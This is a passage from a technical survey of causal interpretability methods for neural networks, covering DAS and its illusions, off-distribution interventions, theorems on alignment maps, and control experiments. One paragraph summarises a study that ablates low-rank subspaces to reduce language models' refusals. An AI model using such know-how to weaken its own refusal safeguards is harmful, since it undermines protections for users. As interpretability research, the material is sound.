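Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that the direction everyone agrees is right also fails the null-space test. In the toy network, that direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the null space is the plane at right angles to them. Removing the third unit's null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). The source and base differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a dot product of 0.8 with this remainder. Adding 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the base raises the output by 0.8, to 1.8, whereas patching along the whole third unit gives 5.

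The same calculation for other directions shows how little the test says about this network.

| Direction of the swap | Hidden units after the swap | Output | Output without the null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |
| Direction in which activations vary, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 |
| Direction of the output weights, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 | 5 |

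All four swaps succeed, and the mixed direction does better on the test than the third unit. However, the result of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales both parts to length one, and they expect this to strengthen their objection. In this network it removes the objection, because the remainder becomes a unit vector along the output weights and the swap gives 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the mixed direction. With a single output, only one direction is orthogonal to the null space, so the rescaled test passes every direction that has any effect on the output.

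The test is informative only after someone decides where the boundaries between components lie. The mixed direction fails if the first two units form an MLP, as shown above, but passes if all three form a single layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They rotate the hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes the first coordinate. The hidden values are then (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). Now the mixed direction carries the signal, the second coordinate is disconnected and the third is dormant. They answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that a good explanation should keep components with different jobs separate.

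Wu and colleagues also argue that null-space parts are normal in distributed representations, because the directions in which a layer's activations vary across inputs need not be the ones that later weights use. The GPT-2 results support this point. The null space takes up at least three quarters of the MLP's hidden layer, so a random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length there, while the MLP direction has only about 42%. A large null-space part is therefore not suspicious by itself. The stronger evidence against the MLP direction is that swapping the whole layer does nothing useful and that a random MLP works just as well.

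### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree about the measurements. In their replication, Wu and colleagues found that one-dimensional DAS flipped 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP. They also traced the position signal to the attention part of layer 8, where the score rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output.

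Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree about whether the MLP direction would have misled researchers. Wu and colleagues regard flipping only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, because GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these sentences right. They also warn that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. It halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which is a negligible change. But GPT-2 Small's average logit difference is about 3.3, far larger than in that example, and a 46.7% fall takes the odds from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that supplies half of the change matters even if it flips few answers.

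A strict threshold for flipped answers would have ruled out the MLP direction, but not the directions that changed facts. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the facts experiment came from a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to learn to return the source's answer, and the direction would probably not work for other facts. This criticism is fair, since a single pair barely constrains a search through thousands of dimensions. It applies less to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

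Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper. In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the word "illusion" but say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the network. In the toy network, one can replace the disconnected and dormant units with their sum and difference, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Both directions carry the input, and they contribute x and −x to the output. The third unit adds another x, so the network computes x − x + x. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the network as copying the input by more than one route, and would count a similar case in a language model as a discovery about its causal structure.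 Makelov and colleagues describe the same weights as one working route and one dormant one.

No ordinary input can distinguish the two descriptions, because the extra copies always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that a trained model would contain many strong features that cancel almost exactly, and the result with the random MLP supports their view. If random weights also provide such a pair of directions, finding a pair in a trained model doesn't show that training built two mechanisms. A researcher who wants to know what the model does with ordinary inputs should not count the MLP direction as the model's representation of name position.

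### When interventions create activations that no input produces

Ordinary inputs to the toy network only produce activations of the form (x, 0, x). The mixed swap produces (3, 2, 1), which does not have this form, but neither does (1, 0, 5), which results from swapping the third unit. So an off-distribution activation is not enough to disqualify an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such activations are and when they mislead.

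Activations outside a concept's normal region are hard to avoid when swapping coordinates. Suppose that a concept's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that swaps of individual coordinates always stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A rectangle aligned with the axes has this property, but a disc or a tilted rectangle does not. The same reasoning applies to DAS, which swaps coordinates after a rotation.

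The paper also measured the problem in language models. It compared ordinary activations with those produced by adding a difference of means, by reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder, and by Boundless DAS in the Alpaca experiment on prices. It used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other.

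Some of this divergence is harmless, such as any change in the null space of all later computation. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on a coarse feature of a coordinate, such as its sign. Suppose this is true of coordinate b, which is ±1 in short texts and ±3 in long ones. Copying b = 1 from a short text into a long one creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the model's output is the same as with b = 3. The swap is still good evidence that b controls the answer.

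Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. An input of 5 would set the toy network's hidden units to (5, 0, 5), while the mixed swap sets them to (3, 2, 1). The output weights map the difference, (−2, 2, −4), to 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so it is harmless for a claim about what the layer passes on but misleading for one about which units carry the signal.

The more serious cases involve nonlinear units. One of the paper's examples is a network with a four-number activation h and three later units:

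- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the three units add up to more than zero and B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of activation. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either kind of B activation changes the output from B to A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
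|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First kind of B, after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second kind of B, after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds in both cases. For the first kind of B, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input. The paper calls this a hidden pathway. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector moves activations along the network's own route from B to A.

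The paper supports this reading by moving the steered activation to the nearest point between the two A activations. The network then no longer outputs A, which the paper takes as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the ordinary region. This check is weaker than it seems, because an average of ordinary activations need not behave like any of them. Both steered activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, where the network outputs B. So the second kind of B also fails the check, even though steering it worked through unit 1, which the network also uses for some ordinary A inputs.

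An off-distribution activation can also cause trouble that appears only in some contexts. The paper extends the example with a third answer, C, and a number c that stands for the rest of the context. The scores for the three answers are:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + c − 1

After steering the first kind of B, A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. C scores c − 0.5. At c = 0.5 the answer is A, as intended, but at c = 1 it is C. Ordinary activations lead to C only when c is above 1.25. A researcher who tested steering only in contexts with low values of c would see it succeed.

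### Keeping swaps close to ordinary activations

To fix this, the researchers add a penalty to the DAS training loss. Suppose a swap should leave one variable at u and another at w. The researchers find ordinary inputs for which the variables have those values, average the activations from those inputs, and use the average as a target. The penalty increases with the distance between the edited activation and the target, and with the angle between them.

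The first test of the penalty used Boundless DAS on Alpaca. With a small weight on the penalty, the edited activations moved closer to ordinary ones and the IIA stayed as high as before. Many subspaces therefore satisfy the behavioural test about equally well, and the penalty favours those whose edits keep activations closer to ordinary ones.

A second experiment used artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. The researchers replaced the usual loss with the penalty, applied only within the causal subspace. This reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 and barely changed the IIA (0.997 with the usual loss, 0.999 with the penalty). When the researchers learned a subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another, the penalty gave higher accuracy. Across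 30 runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. Off-distribution activations therefore matter in practice, even to someone who isn't interested in the model's mechanism.

The remedy needs ordinary inputs with every combination of values that a swap can produce. Few of the existing Alpaca prompts met this requirement, so the researchers had to generate more. If two variables always change together, no suitable inputs exist.

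Staying close to ordinary activations also doesn't identify the direction that later layers read. In the three-unit network, the target for a source input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The mixed swap ends 4.9 away from this target and the third-unit swap ends 4 away, so the first version of the penalty would correctly prefer the third unit. But a swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 matches the target exactly, and half of that direction's squared length comes from the disconnected unit. The penalty favours the directions in which activations vary. The paper warns that smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and it offers no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

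### A subspace that holds the answer instead of the truth

A swap can work through the model's normal computation and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which concept a subspace represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) studied how three instruction-tuned language models judge whether arithmetic statements are correct. Swapping activations in a subspace found by DAS could correct the models' wrong judgements, so the subspace seemed to represent arithmetic truth. But on new examples, a probe trained on the subspace to predict whether a statement was true did no better than chance, while a probe trained to predict the model's own judgement was always right.

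Intervening on a subspace that holds only the model's prediction can easily correct mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly accepts "27 + 38 = 75". Copying either the prediction or a representation of truth from a false statement that the model correctly rejects would make it reject this one too. The two interventions have different effects only if the model misjudges the source. If the source is a false statement that the model accepts, copying a truth variable should still produce a rejection, but copying the prediction would produce an acceptance. If the model judges most of the sources in an experiment correctly, the IIA can hardly distinguish truth from prediction.

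The probe results also depend on the test examples. If the model had been right 80% of the time, a subspace that held only its predictions would have let a probe guess the truth 80% of the time. Since the probe for predictions was perfect and the probe for truth was at chance, the model's predictions on these examples must have been almost unrelated to the truth. On such examples, the truth probe would have scored above chance if the subspace held anything that tracked truth independently of the prediction, provided that a probe could read it.

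The result shows only that this subspace doesn't contain the correct answer, which the models may still represent elsewhere. In a related task, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered both the model's answer and the correct result of a sum from the model's activations, whether or not the model's answer was right. Probes could also predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model would answer correctly. If the models in the DAS study are similar, they may have represented the correct answer in a form that didn't control their output. DAS would have missed it, because its loss rewards only control of the output.

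The models also did better at the task when prompted to reason step by step. According to *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, this reasoning bypassed the subspace. So intervening on the subspace was enough to change answers the models gave directly, but they could reach correct answers without it.

This mistake is most likely just before the output, where one direction can control a yes/no answer regardless of which concept the model used to reach it. A swap there can succeed whether the proposed variable is truth, probability or agreement with the user, as long as all three predict the same answers in the test.

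Interventions can also fail even when the activations contain a linear signal for the concept. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that require searching and backtracking. Its activations contained a statistically significant linear signal of whether the reasoning was on the right track. The researchers tried directions from linear probes, differences of means and direct optimisation, but none consistently improved the model's reasoning.

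They question whether the linear representation hypothesis is enough to find useful directions for reasoning. Another explanation is that the signal describes the state of the search without controlling it. Even if the model uses the signal to decide when to backtrack, setting it to "on the right track" wouldn't supply the correct next step, and might stop the model from abandoning a bad one. A more direct test would therefore measure whether changing the signal changes how often the model backtracks, rather than whether it improves reasoning.

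## What theory says interventions can identify

Suppose that a swap produces the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts for every pair of inputs. Whether this shows that the network runs that algorithm depends on the alignment map, the function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates before the swap. DAS restricts this map to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. In that case, a perfect match gives no information about how the network works.

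### The theorem and its five assumptions

The proof assumes that:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so each activation still identifies its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network clearly prefer it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
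- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

These assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail because some models can't rank certain tokens first whatever the activation, but this seems rare in practice.

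The small network from the first section shows how the proof works. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. In this example, the alignment map numbers the four possible input pairs and writes each pair's number in both new coordinates.

| Input | Activation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) |
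| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) |

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so the map can send them back to any activation that isn't already taken. The coordinates also identify both inputs, so whoever builds the map can work out the algorithm's answer and pick an activation that produces it.

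Suppose the algorithm stores the first input in a variable V, then checks whether V and the second input are both 1. The swap sets V to 0, so the answer should be "false". The map can send (1, 3) to the activation (0.5, 0.5), whose sum is 1.

Another algorithm for the same task stores in V whether the two inputs are equal, then checks that V is true and that the first input is 1. The source's inputs are equal and the base's first input is 1, so the answer should be "true". The map can send (1, 3) to (1, 1) instead, which sums to 2. Treating the other 11 mixed pairs the same way gives either algorithm an IIA of 1.00. The construction depends on which activations lead to which answer, but not on how the network computes the answer.

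The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs. There are more real numbers than entries in any list, so there are always enough numbers to label the inputs and enough unused activations for each answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

### Why rank depends on the class of maps

The proof gives every variable a single coordinate, however many values the variable has. So if any invertible map is allowed, r* is 1 for every variable in every algorithm the theorem covers. The coordinate doesn't isolate the variable either, because it contains the number that identifies the whole input. A claim that a concept has low rank is therefore informative only relative to a stated class of maps.

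Less contrived maps also change the rank. If weekdays lie on a circle and the map is a rotation, swapping one day for another takes two dimensions. If the map instead describes each point by its angle and its distance from the centre, swapping the angle alone gives the right day in all 42 cases, so the rank is one. If researchers can swap only individual neurons and the circle's plane is tilted across the whole layer, they might have to swap thousands. As the class of maps grows, r* can only stay the same or fall.

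In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, so requiring the map to be smooth would not solve the problem for a finite set of test inputs. The constraint has to limit how complicated the map can be, as requiring it to be a rotation does.

The ambiguity from an unrestricted alignment map goes further than those that affect steering and erasure, because it leaves no definite number of dimensions that matter. Such a number can still exist when null-space directions leave a steering vector undetermined, or when stretching the coordinates changes an iterative erasure count.

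### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To see whether flexible maps matter in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three classes of maps. The first used the neurons as they are, the second allowed rotations, and the third used reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are invertible by construction. Adding layers or widening them makes a RevNet more flexible.

One experiment used the task from the original DAS experiments, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations as the map, the IIA for the equality relations fell sharply at the third layer, as if the network no longer represented them separately. With a RevNet, it was close to perfect at every layer. A researcher using the more flexible RevNet would therefore lose the evidence about where the network represents each relation.

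The RevNet also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%. Random layers preserve a lot of information about the objects. A flexible map can compute the equality relations from that information and then produce an activation that leads to the right answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

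The results were more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues used the name task from the previous section with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. At the middle layer, a RevNet gave an IIA of 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although none of them can do the task. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

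These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score is possible even when the network does not solve the task, because swapping between different inputs usually creates a new combination of coordinates. The map can send that combination to an activation that produces the right answer, regardless of what the network would have output without the intervention.

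The rotation results followed the model's own performance more closely. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed, and rotations came close to it only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as evidence that training creates a linear representation of the variable, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

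None of these experiments was a search for a low-rank subspace. The swaps in Pythia covered half of the activation's dimensions, and the 80% result used eight of 16 dimensions for each relation. In the small trained networks, a one-layer RevNet generally did better when it was wider and when the swap covered more dimensions. A more flexible map can therefore partly make up for a lower rank, so ranks found with different classes of maps aren't comparable.

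### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but Sutter and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that training can find the map from limited data or that the map will work on inputs it wasn't built for. They compare the construction to extreme overfitting because it requires complete information about the network and its activations.

One hypothesis, in which the variable was the identity of the first object, failed even with a RevNet, and the IIA stayed at about 50% for all three classes of map. The RevNet scored over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was probably too small.

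Their measurements suggest why this is hard. At the third layer, the closest activations with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for activations with different answers. The activations still contained information about the first object, but in differences too small for a map to use easily. A flexible search can therefore still reject a hypothesis, but the rejection may be due to the size of the RevNet.

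In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in training. When the training and test names were different, the RevNet found no alignment with the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. It still aligned perfectly with the trained model, where a rotation also scored fairly well. This suggests that the map for the random model depended on the particular names, while the trained model represents the order of names more generally.

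However, new inputs don't always reveal which algorithm a network uses. In another task, the input contains three pairs of objects. Let a, b and c stand for whether the objects in each pair are equal. The correct output is (a and b) or (b and c), which is the same as b and (a or c), so an algorithm can follow either formula. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of one formula at the second layer, so they knew which algorithm each of these networks used.

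| Network trained to use | Rotation, (a and b) or (b and c) | Rotation, b and (a or c) | RevNet, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| b and (a or c) | about 0.65 | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the RevNet could hardly distinguish the two. The test inputs were new random vectors, so the RevNet hadn't simply memorised the examples.

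A network could pass for the wrong algorithm because real activations also keep traces of the inputs a, b and c, which a RevNet can presumably amplify. For example, if only a is true in the base and only b is true in the source, swapping in b under the second formula should make the answer "true", because a and b are then both true. If the network stored only the values of "a and b" and "b and c", a swap would change nothing, since both are false for the base and the source.

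New random vectors come from the same distribution as the training vectors, so a map that has learned to compare objects can handle them. New names are a harder test because they differ systematically from the names used in training. Testing generalisation can therefore rule out some false alignments, but how many depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

### Whether a flexible match explains anything

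The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any pairing between physical states and computational states is allowed, the claim that an object implements a computation becomes trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of this argument, because the theorem holds even when interventions on the object must match interventions on the computation.

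They respond by defining implementation relative to a class of maps. They accept that if the class has no limits, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Although this minimal notion may lack explanatory value, they still find it useful because a perfect map would let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables.

One example is a circuit that compares two pairs of objects and stores two bits. The first bit, d₁, is 1 when the first pair matches. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. The circuit outputs d₂ and never uses d₁. But the second pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal, so a map can re-express the two bits as "first pair matches" and "second pair matches".

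Suppose that only the first pair matches in the base, so its bits are (1, 0), and that neither pair matches in the source, so its bits are (0, 1). Swapping the source's value of "first pair matches" into the base should leave two pairs that don't match, so the answer should be 1. In the circuit's own bits, this swap changes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output is 1. The swap succeeds because it changes the stored answer as well as d₁, since changing d₁ alone would not affect the output.

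Geiger and colleagues argue that such a match would be enough if we cared only about one fixed behaviour of one system. But we usually want to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help. The numbering map above, for instance, has a separate entry for each pair of inputs and no rule for a new input.

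The case for linear maps is stronger because later layers can easily read linearly available information. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handle variations of a task, such as a price question in a different currency. Geiger and colleagues also favour simple algorithms, since there is evidence that networks that generalise well tend to find compressible solutions.

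This is a convincing reason to prefer simpler maps, but it leaves open how simple they should be. If a rotation scores 0.90 and a small RevNet scores 0.99, it is unclear whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and note that researchers never settled a similar debate about how complex a probe should be. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to differ between systems and tasks. They also note that nobody had shown a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers had mostly searched with linear maps, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that models don't do this.

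Even when the maps are restricted, several explanations may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) applied the field's criteria and found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit can have several interpretations. Several algorithms can also match one network, as the two counting algorithms did in Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks. One algorithm can also match several subspaces.

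### What known blocks make identifiable

Additional assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that a representation's coordinates fall into known blocks and that each block determines one concept exactly. They ask which changes of coordinates guarantee that each concept still has its own block and that setting the block still sets the concept.

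The permitted changes are provably exactly those that apply an invertible function to each block separately and then reorder the coordinates. The record of which coordinates belong to which concept must be updated to match the new order. Any other change breaks the arrangement for at least one set of concepts that the blocks could represent.

If a change of coordinates mixes blocks, it can become impossible to set a concept by fixing one coordinate. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two bits, each representing its own concept, and replace them with y₁, which is 1 when the bits differ, and y₂ = x₂. The first concept now depends on both new coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 requires y₁ to equal x₂, which is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, so no fixed value of y₁ sets the first concept to 0 on every input.

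Some changes outside the permitted class still preserve a particular concept. Suppose a block contains the bits x₁ and x₂, but the concept is only whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever a given bit in another block is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether x₁ and x₂ differ. The theorem excludes such changes because they would alter other concepts that the block could represent.

The permitted changes of coordinates preserve the number of coordinates in a block but can change how many of them are needed to determine the concept, so only the block's size is well defined. For example, if angle and distance replace the original coordinates of a two-dimensional block for the day of the week, the block still has two dimensions, but the angle alone now determines the day. Zaghw and colleagues conclude that researchers should intervene on whole blocks.

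This starts from an arrangement that someone has already found, so it doesn't refute Sutter and colleagues' theorem. If the blocks came from the numbering map, the permitted changes would preserve that arrangement too. The blocks therefore need separate evidence. Some methods provably recover them, up to changes of the permitted kind, if the blocks are statistically independent or the data are the sum of their contributions.

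Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the second case with artificial data. They trained eleven autoencoders, which compress data into a few coordinates and reconstruct it, from different random seeds and used one as the reference. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates. Only four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, edits translated block by block from the reference model had nearly the intended effect. Their error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data.

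The autoencoders' structure matched the process that produced the data, and labelled examples showed which block held which concept, yet training failed for six of the ten. Researchers studying a language model usually don't know how its concepts combine, so they can't assume that a learned block is the right one.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they want to know and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, using refusal as an example.

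| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
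| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a fully specified change to the activations by running the same prompt again with that change. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about such claims when they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers need an edit that changes this recognition and nothing else.

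In their terms, a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation consistent with the evidence. The number of dimensions can therefore be identifiable even when the direction is not, as in the earlier example of steering for formality. For swaps, if only rotations are allowed, the smallest rank that works can be well defined even when several subspaces of that rank work.

What can be identified also depends on how the data vary. Sparse shift autoencoders, one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

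A search for a causal subspace also can't separate two concepts that always change together in its examples, as with truth and probability in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish statements. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

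## How causal claims about a subspace are checked

An intervention on a subspace can work even if the model doesn't use that subspace for the concept. Any edit of the same rank might have worked, or the search for the subspace might have created the effect. The subspace might also work only on the prompts used to find it, or editing it might change several concepts at once. Each possibility needs its own check. Researchers can also test the method itself on a network whose workings they already know.

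### Random subspaces

Researchers repeat the intervention with random directions to check whether any edit would have the same effect. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, a study of how language models refuse requests. They used five categories of request, including scams and sexual content. For each request, they recorded the activations under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and took the difference. Within each category, they kept the two directions along which these differences varied most.

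In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing a category's rank-2 subspace changed the log-odds of refusing requests in that category by 3.1 to 5.0 on average. Removing random rank-2 subspaces had an effect 147 to 319 times smaller.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem because, as in the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, a few random directions out of several thousand contain almost none of the activations' variance. A control with matching variance or shuffled labels would be harder to beat.

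The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, where a random rotation lowered the IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. A random subspace with 5–10% of the dimensions would carry, on average, only 5–10% of a linear effect, and that would seldom change a yes to a no. The drop therefore shows that the learned directions matter, but not that they are the only ones that would work.

Every steering vector has rank one, so a control for steering should match how far the activation moves as well as the rank. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance to compare steering methods, because the same strength setting can produce a small edit in one method and a large one in another.

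### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

A learned search can easily beat random directions without finding a mechanism, because it tries many directions and keeps the best. One test for this is to run the search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance when comparing two pairs of objects. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The small networks are consistent with Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, but the large ones suggest that a search can find useful directions by accident when the hidden layer is large enough.

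Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test at the scale of a language model by applying Boundless DAS to the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, the architecture behind Alpaca. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. At the tokens that scored near 66%, the search had found a way to make the network output "yes" or "no", but not to control which one. It could also make the network output "dog" or "give". The IIA fell to 0% on all the transfer tests described below and when they used the learned subspace on a second random network. A high score on the training task alone would therefore have been weak evidence about Alpaca.

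Arbitrary labels allow a similar check on a trained model. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built 29 tasks from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. For example, "The author near the senators" takes "is", while "The authors near the senators" takes "are". They used seven methods to find a single direction in Pythia models, swapped the activations along it, and measured the change in the log-odds of the two words. If the odds of "is" over "are" go from 9 to 1 before the swap to 1 to 9 after it, the effect is the natural log of 81, or about 4.4.

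For the control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give" and kept the sentences in the same two groups. There is no reason for a model to link a plural subject with "give", so a method that can produce this link is adding something that was not in the model. They subtract the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and call the difference selectivity, a word other researchers use for leaving other concepts unchanged.

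| Method | Effect, 70M model | After subtracting control | Effect, 6.9B model | After subtracting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but in the larger model, correcting for the control removes about three quarters of that effect, and DAS then ranks below the probe and the difference of means. Arora and colleagues infer that much of DAS's advantage comes from training on the model's output.

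The subtraction may penalize DAS too much, however. In the earlier sentiment example, the two activations differ by d = (0.6, 0.8) and the output rises fastest along (1, 0), so the best direction gives 0.8 and the difference of means gives 0.6. Suppose that for "dog" and "give" the output rises fastest along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d. The difference of means then has no effect, but DAS can train a new direction halfway between d and (0.8, −0.6) and get 0.5. After subtraction, DAS scores 0.3 and the difference of means scores 0.6, even though DAS found the best direction for the real task. The control shows that the size of a DAS effect is inflated, but a low score after subtraction doesn't show that the direction is bad.

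### New prompts and new output words

A subspace may also work only because it fits the details of its training prompts. Besides testing Alpaca with a new price range, Wu and colleagues ran two more tests on the subspaces for both bounds, changing other parts of the prompt without retraining.

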